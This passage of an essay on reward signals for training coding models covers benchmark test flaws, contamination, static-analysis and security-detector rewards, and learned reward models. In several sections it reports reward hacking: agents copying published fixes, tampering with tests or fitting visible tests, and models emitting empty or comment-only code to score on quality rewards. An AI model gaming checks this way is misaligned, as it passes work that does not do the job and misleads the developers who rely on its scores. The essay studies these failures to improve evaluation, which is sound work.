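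The best evidence about false negatives comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. It was the standard measure of coding agents until OpenAI stopped using it on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

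To look for faulty tests, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a solution that gives the function any other name fails before the tests run.

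Using such a test as a reward would penalize some correct solutions. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, four of them solve the problem, and only one of those four happens to use the name the test requires. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38, so training discourages three correct solutions as much as the four broken ones. Tests fit Sutton's lesson because they check only what a program does, but this one also constrains how the program is written.

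Contamination means that a model has seen the test material during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

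Scores have kept rising since. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists Claude Opus 5 first at 97.00% on 1 September 2026, and two other models above 96%. The company has archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it, because scores have saturated. A score of 97% means passing 485 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 tasks are flawed, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of them. It may have guessed some of the unstated details from the surrounding code, but remembering the original fixes would also explain the result.

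OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited the 731 public tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit also found false positives, where an incomplete solution could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little.

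The likely cause is how the tasks are made. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every published score to come with a record of what reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require and how the developers checked for leaks. He points out that OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers can't recalculate scores without the broken tasks.

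These audits also matter for training, because large training sets are built the same way as the benchmarks. A set of 800,000 tasks, however, is too large for any team of engineers to review.

### A model that checks the tests

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a model that judges whether each task's instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The model explores the task's code, runs commands and reads the tests. The team had found instructions of only a few words, instructions that relied on private discussions, and tests that required the solution to reproduce a spelling mistake.

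The team evaluated the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human annotators, measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' positive verdicts that the judge also gave. The version that best matched the annotators was given some worked examples and the original fix.

| Question | Precision | Recall |
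|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction clear? | 100.00% | 83.12% |
| Do the tests match the instruction? | 75.93% | 87.23% |

Unclear instructions are fairly easy to spot, but checking whether the tests match the instructions is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests cover. If a positive verdict means a match, about a quarter of the tasks that the judge approved on this question had tests that the annotators considered unsuitable. Filtering with this judge therefore reduces the problem but still leaves some tasks with unsuitable tests.

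Even so, a model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be of low quality, so a developer who kept them for their difficulty would have used computation on tasks with unreliable rewards.

Tests at this scale therefore depend on a learned judge, but only to choose, before training starts, which tests to use. The model is never rewarded for the judge's approval during training, so it has less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes than it would if the judge scored every program.

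### Monitoring how the model passes

Even a well-matched test checks only the final code. The Qwen Team had closed some obvious loopholes by deleting later changes from each project's history and cutting off network access for tasks that did not need it. Agents still looked for other ways to pass, such as finding the published fix, interfering with the tests or fitting their code to the visible tests.

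The team therefore added a monitor to reinforcement learning. It records the agent's actions and applies a penalty when they match a list of suspicious patterns. This almost eliminated passes with a detected shortcut and raised the share of legitimate ones. A developer who looked only at the test results would have seen the two kinds of pass added together.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Legitimate passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Legitimate passes, with monitor |
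|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.84% | 36.49% | 65.68% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.49% | 50.73% | 67.17% | 66.33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.04% | 33.43% | 50.40% | 50.27% |
| Average | 68.79% | 40.22% | 61.09% | 60.53% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better on all three benchmarks when judged only by test results. Its legitimate passes fell sharply late in training while its overall pass rate stayed high, so the developer could not have seen the drop from the reward alone.

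The monitor is a less comfortable hand-written criterion than a test because it concerns how the agent reached its answer. A programmer who found that somebody had already fixed a bug would be right to use the fix. The Qwen Team forbids this in training because it wants the model to learn to fix new bugs, which a model that only copies existing fixes could not do. The rule can therefore be defended as part of the goal. But any list of forbidden behaviour may also match an innocent search for documentation, and the team's figures count every match as a shortcut.

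The team also has to keep updating the list. After each period of training, a reviewing model examines a sample of recent attempts, especially those that passed or that set off the monitor. When it finds a new shortcut that keeps recurring, the team adds a pattern for it before training continues. Sutton might approve of using computation for part of this work, but each pattern is still an explicit rule about a known shortcut. A more capable model may find one that the list doesn't cover and the reviewing model doesn't recognise.

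### What reviewers reject after the tests pass

Code can pass a fair test without cheating and still be unwanted. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied this twice by having people review code that agents wrote for real projects.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its solutions passed the original developers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the solutions, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

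| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the main function, the researchers found problems about as often in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Four solutions are far too few for a reliable rate, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that passed. The original developers needed 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent's work would still have been useful to them.

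METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each solution, without knowing who or what had written it.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR used that figure as the standard, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores with maintainers were still 24.2 percentage points lower on average than their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

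Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code, so they were ordinary false positives. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to poor code quality alone and fewer to failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes.

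Maintainers also reviewed some solutions that had failed the tests, and found a valid solution for only one of 27 tasks. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that most of the difficult tasks it audited had faulty tests. However, the samples differ, and METR's is small. A solution that fails a faulty test can also deserve rejection for another reason.

METR gave the models only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage to human developers, who can respond to a reviewer's comments. But it also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. All five models are at least a year old, so the gap may be quite different today.

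In Silver and Sutton's terms, the maintainers' verdicts are human prejudgements, because nobody merged the rejected code and measured how much trouble it caused. METR raises the possibility that agents will need documentation and tidy formatting less than people do, but considers this somewhat unlikely because such standards help as projects grow.

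## Quality scores computed without running the code

Maintainers reject some working code because it is verbose or ignores a project's conventions, but they could not review every attempt in a training run. Static analysers can score every attempt, because they need no tests and return a result almost at once. Sutton's argument applies to these scores more than to any other hand-written criteria for code, because most analyser rules record what experienced programmers believe good code looks like, whereas tests specify what a program should do.

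### Counting paths, operators and lines

The best-known measure of this kind is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code. A tool draws the code as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each possible move from one step to another, and then calculates:

complexity = edges − nodes + 2 × connected components

A single function forms one connected component, so the last term is 2. Take a function that decides whether a library user can borrow a book:

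```python
def can_borrow(user, book):
    if user.banned:
        return False
    if book.on_loan:
        return False
    return True
```

Its graph has six nodes: two conditions, three return statements and the exit. Each condition has two outgoing edges and each return statement has one, to the exit, which makes seven edges. The complexity is therefore 7 − 6 + 2 = 3, or one more than the number of conditions.

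*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) lists cyclomatic complexity and linter rules among the characteristics people usually associate with easy-to-understand code. But cyclomatic complexity does not distinguish between programs A, B and C from the database example. None contains a branch, so the safe program, the vulnerable one and the wrong one all have a complexity of 1, the lowest possible.

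The complexity score is also easy to game. Moving the second check in `can_borrow` into its own function would produce two functions with a complexity of 2 each. The highest score in the file would fall from 3 to 2, but a reader would still have to follow the same two decisions, now in two places. Jackson and colleagues describe this small-functions trick.

Maurice Halstead's 1977 metrics count a program's operators (the symbols that do something) and operands (the values they act on). A program's Halstead volume is the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. The Maintainability Index combines this volume with cyclomatic complexity and the number of lines. *Back to the Future* (2026) argues that Halstead's metrics rest on disputed assumptions and lack consistent experimental support, and that some of the relationships they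 seem to reveal follow from how the metrics are defined.

Code can also score better on size-based measures because it lacks features. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares matched Python, Java and C functions written by people and by language models. The models' functions have about half as many lines and a third to a half of the Halstead volume, so they score better on the Maintainability Index. The paper suggests that this may not be a real advantage, because the models probably leave out error handling, input checks and code for unusual cases.

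Somebody who wants a single score has to choose weights as well. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) defines the simplicity of a function's structure as:

simplicity = 1 − (0.5 × complexity/20 + 0.3 × nesting depth/8 + 0.2 × lines/200)

Each fraction has a maximum of 1. `can_borrow` has a complexity of 3, a nesting depth of 1 and six lines, so it scores 0.88. People chose every number in the formula, and some of the choices look arbitrary. The paper justifies the 200-line limit by saying that functions should fit on a screen, but few screens show 200 lines. Because of the maximum, a function with a complexity of 60 scores no worse than one with a complexity of 20.

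### What people understand

Such metrics could still be useful in a reward, however arbitrary their origins, if they tracked how hard code is to understand. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested 121 of them. Most measured the code itself, but 11 measured its documentation and five measured how experienced the reader was.

The researchers took 50 Java methods from ten widely used systems and asked 63 people, mostly students but including 13 professional developers, to understand up to eight methods each. Participants could open related code and search the web. Those who said they understood a method then answered three questions about it, such as what an abbreviation meant or why the method called a certain function. This produced 444 evaluations. None of the 121 metrics captured what people thought they understood or what they actually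 did. Combining the metrics in machine learning models helped, but the predictions were still too inaccurate for practical use.

One of the paper's examples is a four-line snippet that gets a website's cookies and adds them to a request. Readability metrics would rate it highly because the names are clear and the code is short. But a developer who has never used the library cannot tell whether the call that gets the cookies might return nothing or cause an error. Results also varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. How understandable code is therefore depends partly on the reader, and a formula applied to the text cannot measure that part.

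Later work is a little more favourable. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020) reports that Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data with different statistical methods and found a small but significant correlation between code features and understandability. Cognitive complexity, a newer metric from the company SonarSource, gives extra weight to nested code and to breaks in its linear flow. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings in which this metric correlated with the time people needed and with how understandable they found the code. Results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

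De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, repeated the experiment of Scalabrino and colleagues with newer models and added 12,100 readability ratings from another study. Models that scored one snippet at a time often did no better than simple guessing. Guessing is hard to beat when most snippets have the same label, as 48 of the original 50 methods did on one measure. Models that compared two snippets and predicted which was easier to understand beat guessing in 96.8% of the configurations that used average human judgements.

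This is encouraging for GRPO, which only requires comparing several attempts at the same task. But the snippets came from unrelated methods, not from different solutions to one task. The models also learned from human ratings, so their success is not evidence for using a fixed formula.

Kadam's own data support analysers more strongly. He drew a sample of 440 AI-written outputs before looking at any automated score, then rated their readability and maintainability from 1 to 5. He generally gave higher ratings to code in which an analyser reported fewer maintainability issues (a correlation of −0.81). A second engineer, who rated 383 of the outputs without seeing Kadam's ratings or the automated scores, agreed with him fairly well.

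This is consistent with the negative result, because Kadam judged how maintainable the code looked, while the participants in the earlier study had to show that they understood it. An analyser may predict a reviewer's opinion (a human prejudgement, in Silver and Sutton's terms) quite well without predicting how hard a colleague will find it to change the code next year.

### Turning many rules into one reward

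The Consortium for Information & Software Quality (CISQ), an industry body, publishes a list of maintainability, security, reliability and performance weaknesses that tools can look for in source code. The list is written in ordinary language and has no official checker, so Robeyns and Aitchison built a library that combines existing analysers with several of their own. Most findings include a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws.

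| Area | Examples of what the library reports |
|---|---|
| Maintainability | Complex functions, unused code, files of more than 1,000 lines, missing documentation |
| Security | Risk of command injection, weak cryptography, passwords and keys in the code |
| Performance | Joining strings or using the network inside a loop |
| Reliability | Empty error handlers, loops that never end, missing type annotations |

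Some of these rules belong in the goal much more clearly than others. An accidental infinite loop is a defect for anyone who runs the program, but missing documentation matters only if somebody needs it.

The library gives each finding a severity, and each severity a weight: 0.5 for information, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. It adds up the weights of all the findings to get W, and the quality score is:

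quality = 1 / (1 + W)

A program with no findings scores 1. One low-severity finding halves the score, nine reduce it to 0.1, and a tenth lowers it by less than 0.01. Removing the last few findings therefore raises the score substantially, but fixing one problem in a program with many raises it very little. The score is also not adjusted for length, so a longer program has more opportunities to lose points.

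The full reward combines three parts, each between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests + 0.5 × quality

The format part checks that the model wrote one complete block of code, and the tests part is the share of tests passed. Quality counts for more than correctness. Suppose the only finding for the three database programs is the injection flaw in program B, rated medium severity, and program C fails every test.

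| Program | Tests | W | Quality | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and safe | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.40 |
| B: correct, open to SQL injection | 1 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.64 | −0.88 |
| C: tidy, wrong result | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.52 |

The reward now separates A from B, which ordinary tests could not do. But C, the wrong program, scores higher than B, the vulnerable one, so in a group without A, training would push the model towards C. An empty block of code would also earn 0.70 if the analysers reported no findings. With these weights, a program that passes every test beats a program with no findings that passes none only if its W is below 1.5, and a single medium finding raises W to at least 1.5.

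The example does not penalise A for lacking type annotations and documentation, although the library checks for both. If each omission counted as a low finding, A's quality score would fall to 0.33 and its reward to 0.67, below C's 0.70. C would then have the highest advantage in the group, at +1.04 compared with +0.31 for A, so training would favour the one program that never finds the right user. Giving the quality part of the reward only to programs that pass the tests would prevent this, because C would receive just 0.20 for its format.

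### What the combined reward did in training

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models using GRPO, both with and without the quality part of the reward. They used 200 Python problems that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the study, because problems in the standard benchmarks were too simple to show differences in quality.

| Model | Quality score without → with quality reward | Tests passed without → with quality reward |
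|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but this is true only of the two larger models. The reward weights favor the wrong choice when a model has to choose between clean code and working code, but the larger models could usually improve one without giving up the other, so they did not learn to write clean code that doesn't work. The smallest model passed less than a third of the tests to begin with, so tidying wrong programs may have been its easiest way to earn more reward.

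To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed human evaluators pairs of solutions, one from each version of the Qwen model, and asked which was of higher quality. The evaluators did not know which version wrote which. They preferred the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). In one example, the quality-trained model left out an unused import and added type annotations.

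This is good evidence that the score matched what the evaluators liked, at least for this model, but weaker evidence that the code was maintainable, since nobody had to change it. The quality-trained model also passed more tests, so the evaluators may have preferred some of its solutions because they worked.

### Training with a security detector

The analysers in that experiment mixed serious flaws with matters of style. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied security and maintainability separately. Its system, REAL, averages a reward for quality with a reward for passing tests.

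A detector written to find security flaws traces how data moves through a program. To find SQL injection, it marks where user input enters and where the program runs database queries, and looks for a path from one to the other on which nothing makes the input safe. When a visitor supplies the name, program B has such a path but program A does not. The detector covers 18 types of weakness, and its designers preferred false alarms to missed flaws.

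The quality reward is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Program A would earn a total of 1. If C failed every test, B and C would each earn 0.5, so the wrong program would tie with the vulnerable one instead of beating it. A program that cannot run gets −1.

Yao and colleagues also trained versions of their models with only one part of the reward. They did this for SafeSQL, a set of database tasks they built, which includes 85 tasks for the final evaluation. The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters.

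| Reward in training | Passes the tests | Passes the detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on the tests alone made the model better at the tasks, but the programs it wrote were almost always insecure. The number without a detected flaw fell from 75 out of 85 to five. Wu and colleagues had suspected this effect but did not test for it.

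The earlier arithmetic does not fully explain the fall, because if A and B earn the same reward, the tests favor neither the safe query nor the vulnerable one. Building queries out of strings may have been the easier way to pass, but the experiment did not examine this. The fall was also much smaller on SecCodePLT+, a broader set of security tasks, where the share of programs that passed the detector went from 39.0% to 34.8%.

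Rewarding quality alone could reduce correctness. In early experiments on another dataset, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no flaws. In the later experiments, the smallest model showed a similar tendency on general programming tasks. After this training, 99.8% of its programs passed the quality check, but only 4.4% passed the tests, down from 19.7% before training. The 7-billion-parameter model lost very little correctness under the same reward.

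REAL used the same detector to provide the reward and to measure the results, so a score of 100% means only that the detector found no flaws. Other analysers miss many vulnerabilities. Kadam cites a study in which the analyser CodeQL found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. In another study, the analyser Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged between 9.1% and 17%. REAL's detector may be better suited to its tasks than either, but a model could still learn to write flaws that the detector misses.

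When Yao and colleagues used security tests as the quality reward on SecCodePLT+, the largest model wrote code that was both working and secure on 31.7% of tasks, compared with 61.6% when they used the detector. The detector again decided what counted as secure in both cases, which favours the model trained on it. However, that model also passed the ordinary tests more often (75.6% compared with 63.4%), and the detector had no part in measuring that.

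Yao and colleagues say that REAL works without "human-written references or handcrafted rules", but they acknowledge that its detector relies on heuristics. Somebody had to decide which inputs are dangerous, which calls are sensitive and what makes an input safe. The claim makes more sense as a contrast with earlier methods that needed separate rules for each programming task. REAL's rules are still a hand-written criterion, but its designers wrote them once and a computer can apply them to any number of programs, so training can use more computation without more human work.

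Security checks that trace inputs to queries are a better criterion than a limit on function length. If the analysis covers every route from an input to a query, a program that passes cannot have an injection flaw. REAL's maintainability reward has no comparable justification. It treats a program as maintainable if MyPy, a type checker for Python, reports no errors. Training raised the largest model's pass rate on this check from 15.8% to 92.3%, and the model also passed more tests. Correct types prevent some errors, but the result does not show that the code is easier to change.

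### Style and similarity as substitutes for tests

Researchers have also used scores of this kind to teach correctness, mainly because running code is slow. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards:

- **Format:** whether a program can extract any code from the answer.
- **Syntax:** whether the code follows the grammar of the language.
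- **Similarity:** how closely the code resembles a reference solution.
- **Static checking:** the code's score from the linter Pylint, which is out of ten, divided by ten.
- **Execution:** the share of tests passed.

They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems, using one reward at a time. Two, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write code from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with a blank sequence and fill it in over many steps. The table shows the share of problems each model solved on two benchmarks.

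| Model | HumanEval: untrained / Pylint / tests | LiveCodeBench: untrained / Pylint / tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% / 85.4% / 91.5% | 29.7% / 30.0% / 29.1% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% / 85.4% / 84.8% | 33.4% / 33.7% / 33.6% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% / 67.7% / 59.1% | 13.4% / 15.5% / 12.3% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% / 73.8% / 68.3% | 17.4% / 18.9% / 19.9% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to tests and the better choice for three of the four models. Pylint could plausibly help with correctness, because it reports undefined names and unreachable code as well as poor style. But the evidence is weak. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Seed-Coder's lead with the Pylint reward amounts to one problem. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder on easier problems, even the format reward raised its HumanEval score to 91.5%, as much as the tests did on hard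 problems. The format reward only checks whether an answer contains code, so gains of this size do not show that Pylint's score carries information about correctness.

Harder training problems also made the Pylint reward less useful for Qwen2.5-Coder. The model scored 88.4% on HumanEval after training on easy problems, 87.2% after medium ones and 85.4% after hard ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that on harder problems, code that looks clean is more likely to be wrong. DiffuCoder did not follow this pattern.

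For the two models that write from left to right, running the code roughly doubled the training time compared with the fastest rewards to compute, while Pylint added little. If available computation doubles every 18 months, as Sutton assumes, halving the training time will matter less within a couple of years. The study measured only whether programs passed tests, so it does not show whether training on a style score improved the style.

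Similarity was one of the weaker rewards, and it cut DiffuCoder's score on LiveCodeBench from 13.4% to 7.1%. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) had more success with a different form of similarity reward on a much larger model. They wanted to train on real software projects, but running each project's code took a lot of resources and was often impossible without a suitable environment. They therefore collected about 11 million pull requests and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the relevant files, and its reward was the similarity between its change and the one the project had accepted. An answer in the wrong format earned −1.

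The comparison is purely textual. Suppose the accepted fix to program C contains this line:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
```

The reward that Wei and colleagues used depends on how closely a model's code matches one developer's wording, so a wrong fix can score higher than a correct one. A line that searches the column `nickname` instead of `name` does not fix the bug, but its similarity score is 0.96. A line that writes the condition as `? = name` is correct but scores only 0.91.

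Despite this, the resulting 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a model of its size or smaller in February 2025. It also improved at mathematics and other tasks outside its training, whereas a version that learned from worked examples became worse at them on average. The benchmark score was not due to similarity alone, because the system also generated 500 candidate changes for each problem and used tests written by the model to help choose one.

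Rewarding similarity to a human solution goes further against Sutton's advice than a style rule does, because the target is one specific solution that people have already discovered. It was still a practical way to learn from millions of changes when few of them came with a working environment. Chen and colleagues have since turned more than 800,000 pull requests into tasks that a computer can run, which removes much of the reason to settle for similarity.

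### Giving the findings back to the model

An analyser can also guide a model while it writes, without further training. In Kadam's version, the model writes a program and receives up to three findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, with security problems first. It then revises the program. The system keeps the revision only if it passes the task's public examples and has fewer findings than before.

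Kadam compared this loop with best-of-n, giving each method four calls to the model. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the readability and maintainability of the results from 1 to 5, with a control for length.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: single attempt / best-of-four / feedback | Judge's score: single attempt / best-of-four / feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 / 15.3 / 7.8 | 4.30 / 4.73 / 4.53 |
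| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 / 21.8 / 11.3 | 3.55 / 3.92 / 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 / 19.2 / 10.2 | 3.74 / 4.48 / 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 / 20.7 / 10.8 | 3.96 / 4.27 / 3.84 |

Feedback removed more than 60% of the maintainability issues on every model, far more than best-of-four did. Yet the judge preferred the best-of-four programs to the revised ones on all four models. On Gemma 4 26B, it rated the revised code below even the code from a single attempt. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, also preferred best-of-four on three of the four models.

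Human ratings were less clear. Kadam and the second engineer rated the feedback programs 0.14 points lower on average, which is within the margin of error of about 0.26, so it would be too strong to say the loop made code worse than best-of-four. But neither the judges nor the human raters detected any improvement from removing about half of the remaining issues.

The same gap appeared in security. Without feedback, the analyser found at least one security issue in 43% to 49% of the programs written for one set of tasks, depending on the model. With feedback, that fell to between 14% and 16%. On a separate benchmark, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by only five to eight percentage points, which was within the margin of error for each model.

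Combining analysers with tests during training gave better results. Kadam used GRPO to train the two Gemma models, rewarding code that passed the tests with no analyser findings. With four calls, the trained models produced 12.9 and 14.0 issues per 1,000 lines, and the judge's scores were 4.51 and 4.44, at least as good as those for best-of-four without the training. The tests matter because, in the 124 training studies Kadam reviewed, rewards for quality alone tended to produce empty, trivial or very short code, and the reinforcement learning methods that avoided this also rewarded correctness.

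Code can get worse even when it passes its tests and has fewer static-analysis findings. Kadam describes a study of models that repeatedly revised code, in which adding a static analyser as a check increased the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyser's rules could detect insecure code, but they did not detect when the model had removed a safeguard.

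## Criteria learned from people: reward models, judges and user feedback

An analyser cannot detect a missing safeguard unless somebody has written a rule for it. The bitter lesson seems to suggest that we should stop writing rules and let a model learn from people what good code looks like. The criterion could then improve with more examples and more computation, and nobody would have to put it into words. Developers have tried this with preferences between pairs of programs, checklists that a model applies, and the reactions of people who use the code, but each approach still contains decisions that somebody made by hand.

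### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A reviewer may struggle to give a program a mark out of ten but can often say which of two programs is better, and De Silva and colleagues found that models also predict comparisons more reliably than separate ratings. The reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single score, r, instead of more text. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one program to the other. Training then reduces this loss:

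loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose a reviewer prefers program A, which looks up a user safely, to program B, which is open to SQL injection.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that the reviewer prefers A | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training therefore raises A's score relative to B's, and the reviewer doesn't have to explain the choice. With enough pairs, the model may learn to recognise unsafe queries in forms that no analyser rule covers. It may also learn something irrelevant, such as length. If the safe programs in the data are usually longer, a model can reduce the loss by rewarding length alone.

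### Learning quality from the history of real projects

Earlier reward models for code mostly learned to predict correctness. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained a family of models that also score speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security, in eight programming languages. They collected more than 350,000 pairs of code, many of them from the public history of software projects. When a developer replaces one version of a file with another, the change is evidence that the developer thought the new version was better. A change that turned program B into program A, for example, would supply a security pair. The method has four steps:

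1. The researchers search openly licensed projects for changes to a single file, using search terms that language models proposed for each criterion. Small classifiers then pick out the changes that fit.
2. They keep only changes that an established project merged and did not later reverse.
3. Several language models check that each change has one clear purpose.
4. A language model writes an instruction that either version could answer, and the newer version counts as the better answer.

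The rest of the data came from programming contests and from model-written code, including code with deliberately added bugs. Paul and colleagues then built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs and measured how often each reward model gave the better program the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
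|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B, an earlier model for code | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Athene-RM-70B, the best earlier model on average | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Themis, 0.6 billion parameters | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Themis, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

Paul and colleagues call the earlier models largely unusable for anything but correctness. That is fair for AceCodeRM-32B, which did no better than guessing on three criteria, but too harsh for Athene, which was right about three times in four on most of them. Some models that write out an assessment before giving a score did far worse than chance. The researchers attribute this to the models' coarse scores, which probably produced many ties.

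The smallest Themis model has less than a hundredth of Athene's parameters but beats it on everything except correctness, so the right data mattered more than size. However, the benchmark favours Themis, because 1,371 of the 1,499 pairs that test readability and maintainability were found by the same method of searching project histories that produced much of Themis's training data, although they came from different projects and later years. The pairs also record only which version a developer believed was better when making the change. Nobody checked whether the new version was easier to work with afterwards, so the model has learned to predict which code developers expect to be better.

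People still chose the five criteria for Themis, and so decided which kinds of improvement it should measure. Brooks similarly argued that labelled images move the human work to a different place. Themis normally receives a short description of the criterion it should apply, but the descriptions made fairly little difference. A version with 8 billion parameters averaged 89.8% with them and 87.9% when trained without them. The choice of training data mattered much more. The same model trained only on correctness pairs was 62.3% accurate on readability and maintainability, compared with 86.1% for the full version.

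### Rewarding a model with a learned score

Scoring programs to rank them is easier than scoring them to train a model, because a model in training can search for programs that the scorer overrates. Paul and colleagues approximated this problem with pairs of correct and incorrect programs that contained tricks for misleading a judge. The largest Themis model chose correctly in 81% to 83% of these pairs, depending on the language, while the smallest was close to chance. The larger evaluator was therefore harder to fool, as advocates of scaling would hope, but it was still wrong on almost one pair in five.

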